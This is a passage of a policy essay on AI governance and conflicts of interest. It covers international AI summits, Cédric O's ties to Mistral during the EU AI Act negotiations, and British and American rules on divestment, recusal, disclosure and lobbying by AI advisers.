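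Companies from several countries made the same voluntary promise despite rivalry between states. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tahnoon's G42.

### America's refusal of global governance

Governments found it harder to agree at the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The emphasis moved from safety to adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain declined (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, 2025). Britain said it would only sign initiatives in its national interest (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*).

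That refusal would be hard to blame on an executive. The declaration imposed no duties on AI companies, so none of them had much to gain by blocking it. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to the risks.

That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Trump repeated this position at the UN on 22 September 2026, and the next day Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council to take the opposite one.

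At the UN, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called for global cooperation on safety standards. Altman also wanted fast, accurate incident reports and secure channels for sharing them, and said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei said that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company". ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models since their appeals for a slowdown earlier that month.

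Altman's and Amodei's companies could benefit from international standards, because a company that slows down for safety loses less if its foreign competitors must slow down too. But if the two men had as much influence over American policy as their critics suggest, the president would probably not have rejected global regulation the day before they spoke. Six days later Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a domestic accord that contained no international commitment.

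Trump gave competition with China as the reason. He told the UN that the United States was well ahead and that he would keep it that way. Competition between states can prevent an agreement even if no adviser has a conflict of interest, because a government that limits its own companies can't be sure that the other side will do the same.

Rivalry with China explains only part of American policy. A government concerned only with staying ahead would hardly have approved 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies. The administration also cared about trade, revenue and a fragile truce with Beijing, and on exports those aims coincided with Nvidia's. Huang and Sacks both cited competition with China to argue for fewer restrictions on American companies. Huang wanted to sell more chips, and Sacks wanted less review of models. An adviser who says a rule will help China may be right, but officials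 should check the claim with someone who has no commercial interest in it.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

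The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American government's absence fits its position at the UN. The companies' choices are more puzzling, because six weeks earlier Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors in the White House accord, which Microsoft had declined to sign. Google and Meta may have wanted to avoid making commitments to foreign governments or annoying Trump, but neither motive is established.

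The companies that did sign had reason to like the words "where appropriate", which let a developer decide that a test is unnecessary. Governments that wanted as many signatures as possible also had reason to offer that wording. An earlier draft might show who asked for it, as the leaked draft did for parts of the May testing order, but none appears to be public.

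## Mistral, the French government and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is better documented than the Paris Call. Successive versions of its rules for AI developers are public, and so are the limits that a French ethics authority set for Cédric O, who fought those rules. He was France's digital minister until May 2022. A year later he was an adviser to Mistral, a French AI start-up that the rules would cover, and owned part of it.

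O helped found President Emmanuel Macron's party, En Marche, according to his biography at the PRAIRIE Institute, a Paris research centre. He worked as a presidential adviser before he became a minister. According to Fortune (2025), Mistral grew out of a plan for a state-backed non-profit, which its founders dropped in favour of a company. Mistral started in April 2023 under Arthur Mensch, and O was one of its early advisers and major shareholders. O held his shares through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024.

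### What the ethics authority allowed

For three years after leaving office, French ministers need an opinion from the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) before they take paid work in a company. O asked for one when he set up his consulting firm. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) approved the plan on conditions, including these:

- He could not work for, or invest in, a company that he had supervised, signed contracts with or made decisions about as a minister in the previous three years. Doing so is a crime, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison and a €200,000 fine.
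- He could not lobby or otherwise approach the economy and digital ministries for his business until 20 May 2025.
- He could not approach ministers who had served in government alongside him, or his own former staff, for three years after they stopped working together.

The authority suggested that O consult it before investing in a digital company or taking one as a client. Its opinion did not ban him from owning shares in technology companies, although some critics have said it did.

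The first condition did not stop him from investing in Mistral, because the company did not exist while he was a minister. A rule about past dealings will usually not cover a start-up, even if the start-up's main political problem is a law the minister worked on.

The conditions on lobbying also had gaps. They covered members of the government, which under the French constitution does not include the president, so O could apparently still talk to Macron. They also did not mention EU officials in Brussels.

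### The committee and the dinner

In September 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee to advise the government on generative AI. Its members included O, Mensch and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes also had people on the committee.

Borne had been labour minister while O was in office, so she was one of the people he could not approach for his business. Joining her committee did not necessarily break that condition, because the government had approached him, but it gave him the kind of contact the condition was meant to limit.

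Mistral and Meta are competitors, but both released models that anyone could download, so they had little reason to correct each other on rules for such models. The committee reported in March 2024 with 25 recommendations. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition regulator, the recommendations included making France a major centre for computing power and easing access to data. Both would help AI developers. The EU had agreed on the AI Act three months before the report, so the report can't have shaped the deal, although committee members could have spoken to officials before then.

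Mistral also had more direct access to Macron, who invited it and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next. Polu was not a former minister, so O's career can't be the only reason the president listened to start-ups.

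### The rules in dispute

The European Commission's 2021 proposal mainly regulated uses of AI. Software that selects job applicants, for example, would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach was hard to apply to foundation models, the large models that other companies use to build thousands of different products. After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on the developers of these models, however customers used the models.

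Spain, which was negotiating for the EU's governments, then worked on a tiered system with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November Germany, France and Italy rejected it, in what the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called a U-turn under pressure from their own AI companies. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would write model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its limits, and would face no penalties at first, according to Euractiv (2023). In a joint paper, which TechInformed quotes from a Reuters report, the governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology.

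Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all developers of these models | Assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; document the model | Write model cards and follow a code of conduct | Document the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data |
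| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold when the negotiations ended, so Mistral did not initially face the extra duties for such models.

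The threshold is much easier to reach now. Mensch testified in May 2026 that Mistral often builds computing clusters of 40 megawatts and that one AI chip uses about 2 kilowatts. A cluster of that size could therefore run about 20,000 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, one cluster would pass the threshold in about two weeks.

The three governments did not get their main demand, because the final rules are binding and carry fines. But most developers no longer had to assess how their models might affect people's rights. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

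### The criticism and the replies

PYMNTS reports that the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government in parliament that O and Mistral had influenced its position to weaken the Act. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* reports that Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, denied this and pointed to HATVP's role in preventing conflicts of interest. His answer depended on HATVP being able to enforce its conditions.

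HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) approved O's move to the board of a consulting firm in the middle of the dispute and repeated that he could not use the new job to approach his old ministry. In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024), but no outcome appears to be public. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) approved his next company, which makes educational products, but did not discuss whether he had lobbied for Mistral.

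In February 2026 Philippe Latombe, a member of the National Assembly, raised the case of a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and lobbied for it in Brussels. He did not name O. Jean Maïa, the president of HATVP, replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, and said it had recently adopted a plan to monitor compliance more closely (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026)).

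Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner who oversaw the Act, gave evidence to an Assembly inquiry that April. He said that people he knew well had influenced how France received the Act, and that their interests were perhaps too aligned with American positions (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 26* (2026)). He did not name them. Breton was also defending a law he had helped to write.

O answered the same inquiry under oath in May. He said his positions had not changed "one iota" since he was a minister, and that the rules he objected to came later, in September 2023 (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026)). In 2022, while still in office, he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". That is consistent with his testimony if he meant rules for risky uses and large platforms, which he still supports. But the September date is doubtful, because the European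 Parliament had already voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023.

O mainly argued that the law should regulate what people do with a technology. No law regulates hammers, he said, but hitting someone with one is illegal. Cyrielle Chatelain, who was leading the questions, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. O also objected that the compute threshold applies to a model that studies clouds as much as to one built for children. That is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of danger, but it is weaker for general-purpose models, because their developers can't foresee every use. O also overstated the burden when he said that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation. They must notify the Commission but don't need its permission.

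Mensch told the inquiry that regulation favours big companies because they can afford the cost. Mistral has five people working on compliance, which he called manageable for a company of its size but frightening for a new entrepreneur. He also said that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels and win there (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)).

### Microsoft and the European champion

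Mistral and its supporters had argued that strict rules would prevent Europe from having an AI industry of its own. In February 2024, about eleven weeks after the deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with the American company Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models on its cloud. On the same day, Mistral released its most capable model yet, which customers could not download.

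MLex reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks Mistral at least did the big American companies' "dirty work", since their own lobbying had eased off towards the end. The overlap doesn't prove that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Microsoft's €15 million investment was less than 1 percent of Mistral's value at the time.

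The partnership still weakened the argument for looser rules. Officials had weighed the drawbacks against the benefit of an independent European company, apparently without knowing that the company was about to rely on an American one to reach customers. If they had known, they might have asked for more in return.

Mistral has since become a stronger example of what its supporters had in mind. In September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in the company, joined by Nvidia and the American firm Andreessen Horowitz (Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025)). Mensch testified that venture capital funds, mostly American, own less than 30 percent of Mistral. He said that he would have been delighted to have European funds, but that there weren't any.

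### Whether O changed the French position

O had much more access than an ordinary lobbyist. He knew the president, had run the policy area for three years and sat on the prime minister's committee. He also had a clear private interest, because he owned shares in Mistral and duties on foundation models would have cost the company money. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that his shares earned him €23 million, though much of that may have been a gain on paper.

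Mistral more likely wanted to avoid duties it would face as its models grew than to raise its rivals' costs. France opposed a system of tiers, which would have raised those costs effectively by placing the strictest duties on OpenAI and Google.

One clause in the final Act does suit Mistral's business, because it exempts freely downloadable models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Parliament's version had applied to these models too. But the clause also helps Meta, and Hugging Face and other open-source groups had campaigned for lighter rules, so it is weak evidence of a favour to one company.

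French industrial policy is a strong alternative explanation. The government had set aside almost €2.5 billion for a national AI strategy that began in 2018. Electron Libre reports that the state investment bank, Bpifrance, also invested an undisclosed amount in Mistral's first two funding rounds. The French state therefore stood to gain from Mistral's success whether or not O owned any shares. Support for Mistral also extends beyond Macron's allies. Sophia Chikirou, a left-wing opponent of the president, later urged the government to keep the company out of American hands (Chikirou, in *Préserver Mistral AI*).

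Germany took the same position without a former minister like O. The German AI start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder joined the cabinet's retreat that August. Lobbying papers show that Aleph Alpha argued the law should cover applications and not models, which became the German government's view. This suggests that a promising national company could gain access to ministers without such a connection, and that France might well have opposed the rules even without O.

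O probably made a sympathetic government more confident in its position and better informed about the details. There is no public record of what he said to Macron or to officials about the Act, so his influence can't be separated from Mensch's.

### The code of practice and the delay

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, though not the kind of code the three governments had wanted. It explains how developers can meet the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act. Mistral signed and Meta refused, although the two companies had advised the French government together.

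Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. During the drafting, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on and were pressing the Commission to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. Their complaint was mostly about American companies, not former officials such as O.

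The changes to the Act's timetable concern a different part of the law, the duties for high-risk uses such as AI in schools and recruitment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most of them. Mensch was among dozens of European chief executives who had signed an open letter in July 2025 calling for a two-year pause. The Commission had other reasons for the delay, including that the technical standards companies needed were late. Breton noted that journalists also wondered whether the proposal was a concession to the United States.

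This time O took the other side, telling the inquiry that he regretted the delay, particularly for AI that children use, even though the rules would not benefit his education company. His investments therefore do not fully explain his view of the Act.

The Commission has since appointed an adviser who also has industry ties. In June 2026 it said its new envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, would suspend his seats on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027 (Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026)). He arrived too late to have prompted the delay, but he can return to those boards in less than a year, so he still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

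## Safeguards and how well they work

Snabe suspended his board seats but can take them back, which leaves much of his private interest in place. Other remedies go further, but each deals with only part of a conflict, and most apply only to people with an official post.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs | Does it reach informal advisers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment | The chance to profit from shares | Lost gains, possibly tax, and trouble selling private shares | No |
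| Recusal | The adviser's part in affected decisions | Her advice on subjects she may know best | No |
| Blind trust | Her control over her investments and, in time, her knowledge of them | Fees and loss of control | No |
| Public disclosure | Secrecy about the interest | Privacy | No |
| Published waivers | Secrecy about the permission | Very little | No |
| Contact logs | Secrecy about who spoke to whom | Paperwork and perhaps some candour | Yes |
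| Waiting period after office | Part of the value of a future job | Narrower careers for former officials | Only if they used to be officials |
| Balanced membership | Dependence on one side's advice | Time, and a search for informed outsiders | Partly, if officials also consult their opponents |
| Government's own technical staff | Dependence on companies for facts | Salaries and computing power | Yes, by checking their claims |

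Britain has tried most of these remedies on people who advised it about AI, and has published some of the terms in detail.

### What Ian Hogarth sold

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce and later the AI Security Institute. He owned shares in four companies whose business fell within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out his terms in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*:

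- He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, which the department considered outside the taskforce's scope.
- The sale price was the value in June 2023, when he became chair, not the value on the day of the sale.
- He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.
- He stayed out of purchasing decisions that involved companies in which he had a financial interest.
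- He could not share non-public information from the job with his outside interests.

The fixed price is the most useful of these terms. If Hogarth's shares had been worth £100,000 in June 2023 and tripled in value before he sold them, he would still have received £100,000. He could not increase that sum through anything he did as chair, whereas an official who sells at the market price can gain from good news about the company until the day of the sale. Under Hogarth's terms, Emil Michael of the Pentagon would have had to give up any rise in the value of his xAI shares after he took office.

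Divestment removes an adviser's interest in a particular company but not their interest in a future career. Hogarth remained a partner at the venture capital firm Plural. He agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope, but he could expect to keep working as a technology investor afterwards.

A blind trust is an alternative to selling. Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026), considers sale and blind management the most effective ways for ministers to remove a conflict. Under blind management, someone else makes all the investment decisions without the minister's knowledge. This suits a mixed portfolio, because after a year of trading the minister no longer knows what she owns. It would do little to remove Mark Zuckerberg's conflict, because he would know the trust had started with Meta shares and could guess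 that it still held them.

### Where recusal broke down

Matt Clifford, co-founder of the venture capital firm Entrepreneur First, became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. His terms were looser than Hogarth's. He had to sell his holding in Faculty, for no more than it was worth when he signed the agreement, but could keep his other direct holdings. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists 39, including the defence AI company Helsing and the San Francisco Compute Company.

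Clifford could not make new investments in AI or change the size of his AI holdings without written permission. He also had to stay out of government purchasing decisions and any matter in which he had a financial interest. Recusal is workable for a contract with Helsing, but much less so for advice on how Britain should adopt AI, which was the reason for appointing him and could affect many of his companies at once.

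The terms also barred Clifford, for ten weeks after he left the job, from taking part in investment decisions at Entrepreneur First or advising the AI companies it had invested in, unless the department confirmed that he knew nothing confidential of commercial value. Ten weeks would not cover a plan that stayed secret for six months, but he also had to discuss any remaining inside information with the department when he left.

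In 2026 a conflict arose that was harder to manage through recusal. Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. On 2 September he announced that he was joining Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and that he planned to stay on as ARIA's chair. ARIA was already an Anthropic customer, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026).

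Officials had known about the job since 31 July and had approved the arrangement. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Parliament that Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and keep ARIA's information from helping the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. The Next Web notes that nobody had accused him of anything improper.

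ARIA's chair stayed until 6 November under stricter terms. Because of his conflict of interest, ARIA, which funds advanced research, could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, a leading AI company, during those two months. ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether any conflict would be too significant to manage through recusal. McDonald promised a review of his department's procedures but did not say where the limit was. A sensible limit would depend on how much of the job a person can still do after recusal. An official who misses one contract decision a year can still do her work, but the chair of a research funder who must leave whenever AI comes up probably can't.

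Recusal also depends on other people remembering it. In 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, agreed to stay out of a bill on football governance. Officials later asked him to confirm that he was content with the proposed chair of the new football regulator, and he had to write to his ethics adviser, Laurie Magnus, to express regret for his involvement.

### Disclosure that came late

When the government appointed Hogarth, it said only that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them (UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). That September, a House of Lords committee asked for details. The department's most senior civil servant replied in October with a summary but would not publish the agreement because it was commercially sensitive (Munby, 2023).

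DSIT first published Hogarth's interests on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he started and less than two months before his first term ended. It released Clifford's declaration while answering a freedom of information request and cited the public interest (DSIT). The department could have published both at the start, so commercial sensitivity seems a poor reason for the delay.

Disclosure lets outsiders test whether the other remedies are adequate, though it leaves the private interest in place. The New York Times could challenge the White House's account of David Sacks's AI holdings because it had a list of them to count. Disclosure is less useful when it omits how much the holdings are worth, as Clifford's declaration does for his shares in the companies it names.

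### Jobs after office

For two years after leaving office, British ministers must seek advice on new jobs. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave that advice. That month Rishi Sunak, who had been prime minister until July 2024, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He said he would give the money to charity.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the former prime minister's job at Anthropic found no sign that it was a reward for anything he had done in office. He had met the company once, at a roundtable, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. ACOBA also thought his inside information had become less valuable after 14 months out of office, especially given the change of government. That reasoning applies less to his contacts, because people will still return a former prime minister's calls.

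So ACOBA restricted the contacts too. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not:

- lobby the British government for Anthropic or start any contact with it on the company's behalf;
- advise Anthropic on contracts or bids that involved the government;
- advise on anything except strategy, economics and geopolitics, and then only where it did not conflict with his time as prime minister.

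ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job set nearly identical conditions, although Microsoft had far more business with the state. Its agreement with the government covered about £9 billion of spending over five years.

Because the two years ran from his last day as prime minister, most of the conditions expired in July 2026, about nine months after he took the jobs. Only the ban on using privileged information has no end date.

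George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its programme for spreading AI technology and infrastructure internationally. He had left government in 2016 (UKTN's *Former chancellor joins OpenAI to oversee international projects* (2025)), so the two-year rule had not applied to him since 2018. His name and contacts were still valuable, though any secrets he knew probably no longer were. The Institute for Government, a think tank, makes a similar point about former prime minister David Cameron, whose lobbying of ministers for the finance company Greensill was within the letter of the rules because he had waited two years.

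The UK government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) on 13 October 2025, after years of complaints that it had too little power. Sir Laurie Magnus, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, now advises former ministers on the jobs they want to take after leaving office, and the Civil Service Commission advises the most senior civil servants and political aides. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) says ACOBA's work was split among eight bodies and that this was no improvement. Magnus handled 61 applications in his first five and a half months, and took about 15 working days on average to give provisional advice on the more complex ones.

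The main penalty is still a published letter. In June 2026 the Civil Service Commission (2026) wrote to someone who had done consultancy work before receiving final advice, in 2023 and again later. A reprimand more than two years after the 2023 work is unlikely to worry a company that can pay a former minister well.

In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new advisory body, recommended that the British government explore penalties for breaking the Business Appointment Rules, including penalties for employers. It had heard that the rules could not be legally enforced without criminal sanctions (Allott, 2026, in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). Labour MP Phil Brickell complained in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* (Geoghegan, 2026) that the government had still not responded by 24 November.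 France has criminal sanctions, but no outcome of its ethics authority's file on Cédric O is public, so such sanctions don't guarantee a visible result.

### The American bill on temporary officials

The main American proposal is the SGE Ethics Enforcement and Reform (SEER) Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced on 10 April 2025. Its supporters include Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury, Democratic Leaders Introduce Bill to Rein in Musk* (2025). Besides requiring the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) to agree to White House waivers, the bill would make several changes:

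- From her 61st day in government, a special government employee (SGE) would follow the same ethics rules as regular staff, except that limits on outside pay would start only after day 130 (Warren and Stansbury, 2025, in *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*).
- Certain SGEs with large companies could not officially contact the agencies that regulate those companies or do business with them.
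- The government would have to post certain waivers within 14 days and keep a searchable public database of SGEs (Congress.wiki's *SEER Act 2025*).

The 14-day rule could have made Sacks's AI waiver public by mid-April 2025 instead of mid-June. If he worked two days a week, he would have reached his 61st day in late August, more than three months before Trump signed the order against state AI laws. But section 208 applied to him from the start, and he could still have received a waiver if OGE had agreed. OGE's agreement would be a weaker check when the president has just fired its director.

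The limit on contacting agencies would have mattered more for Elon Musk, whose companies dealt with many of the agencies his team was cutting. It might also restrict some members of the president's science council, PCAST, if they are special government employees. It would not have affected Musk's call to Trump in May 2026, when Musk held no government post.

The Senate sent the *SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act of 2025* to its homeland security committee (U.S. Congress, 2025), and Congress.wiki records no progress since the day it was introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The BLAST Act of May 2026, a bill on the revolving door, would enforce a lifetime lobbying ban with up to a year in prison, or five years for knowing and wilful violations, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

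### Whether strict rules drive experts away

The Ethics and Integrity Commission worried that legally enforceable rules could deter talented people from public service. This is a serious objection in AI, where few people have trained a frontier model and many of them own shares in the company that paid for it. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption replies in *The lobbying review* (2026) that the government arguably shouldn't employ people who are put off by fair and clear rules. But such rules could also deter an honest engineer who has most of her savings in private shares that she can't easily sell.

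A better reply is that Hogarth accepted the sale of his Anthropic shares at a frozen price and stayed for about two and a half years. If an expert can't sell her shares, the government could let her keep them provided she gives up the gain, as in the Stability AI arrangement. One case doesn't show how many others would accept such terms, and Hogarth could probably afford to because he was an investor with other assets.

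Governments can hire former AI company staff to work on AI safety, so they don't have to choose between advisers with conflicts of interest and officials who don't understand the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief technology officer. Its American counterpart hired Paul Christiano, who used to lead a safety team at OpenAI. However, nobody knows how many candidates turned the institutes down.

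Publishing appointees' interests does not seem to leave governments without candidates. In August 2026 Sovereign AI, a British government unit, published a conflict declaration for its new managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, whom it had chosen from more than 60 candidates (*Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman*, 2026). But that number is weak evidence of how many were suitable, and the job did not require the rare skills of a frontier researcher.

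The objection is strongest for chief executives. Jensen Huang is very unlikely to sell his Nvidia shares for a part-time council seat. But the government can learn what he knows without appointing him. He can give evidence in public, answer officials' questions or send the engineers who designed the chips. An appointment would also give him early access to drafts and let him claim to be giving neutral advice, and those advantages make his conflict of interest a problem.

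In-house experts have limits too. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. Without a legal right of access, even skilled testers depend on companies' willingness to share their models. Staff can also leave for the companies they test, as Elizabeth Kelly did when she moved from the American institute to Anthropic. A government that hires more specialists will therefore need better rules on their next jobs. It will also need to protect their findings from political pressure, which is already a concern at the American testing centre.

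### Reaching advisers without a post

A government can't make informal advisers sell their shares or recuse themselves, because they have no public duties to step back from. But it can require officials to keep a record of calls from these advisers.

Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, who account for 4 to 6 percent of lobbying, according to the Ethics and Integrity Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*. The commission wants companies' own lobbyists to be required to register too, and to report contacts with ministers, senior officials, political aides and senior government advisers, paid or unpaid. That would make lobbying of an adviser like Clifford public.

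The government would also publish its own records of meetings every month, including informal meetings and messages on services like WhatsApp. Spotlight on Corruption reports that the commission suggests raising the maximum fine for breaking the lobbying rules from £7,500 to £75,000. Even the higher figure is trivial for Meta or OpenAI, so the risk of embarrassment would have to be the main deterrent. In *Andy Burnham can make his immediate mark on ethics in public life*, Durrant points out to Starmer's successor that a register of all lobbying would need an act of Parliament. The government could start publishing better records of its own meetings without new legislation.

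White House visitor records have allowed researchers to link executives' meetings with their companies' later share prices, but nobody has shown that publishing such records makes decisions fairer. If officials log only visits, executives can avoid the record by telephoning. A timed log of Trump's calls in May 2026 would have shown whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him before or after he postponed the testing order, but not what they said.

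Logs can also show whom officials are not hearing from. Spotlight on Corruption found that 92 percent of meetings at Britain's business department under the previous government were with corporations and 2 percent were with civil society groups. Meeting another competitor won't help where the whole industry wants the same thing, so officials also need to hear from customers, independent researchers and the government's own testers.

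For an informal adviser, the useful safeguards are duties on the official who receives the advice. A minister can require that nobody changes a safety measure after a private call until the department's specialists have answered the caller's claims. This might delay a decision by a day or two, which is acceptable for most policies but not in every emergency. An American president could adopt the same rule, but his staff can't force him to follow it. They can't even offer a second opinion if they don't know about the conversation, as with Sacks's call in May.
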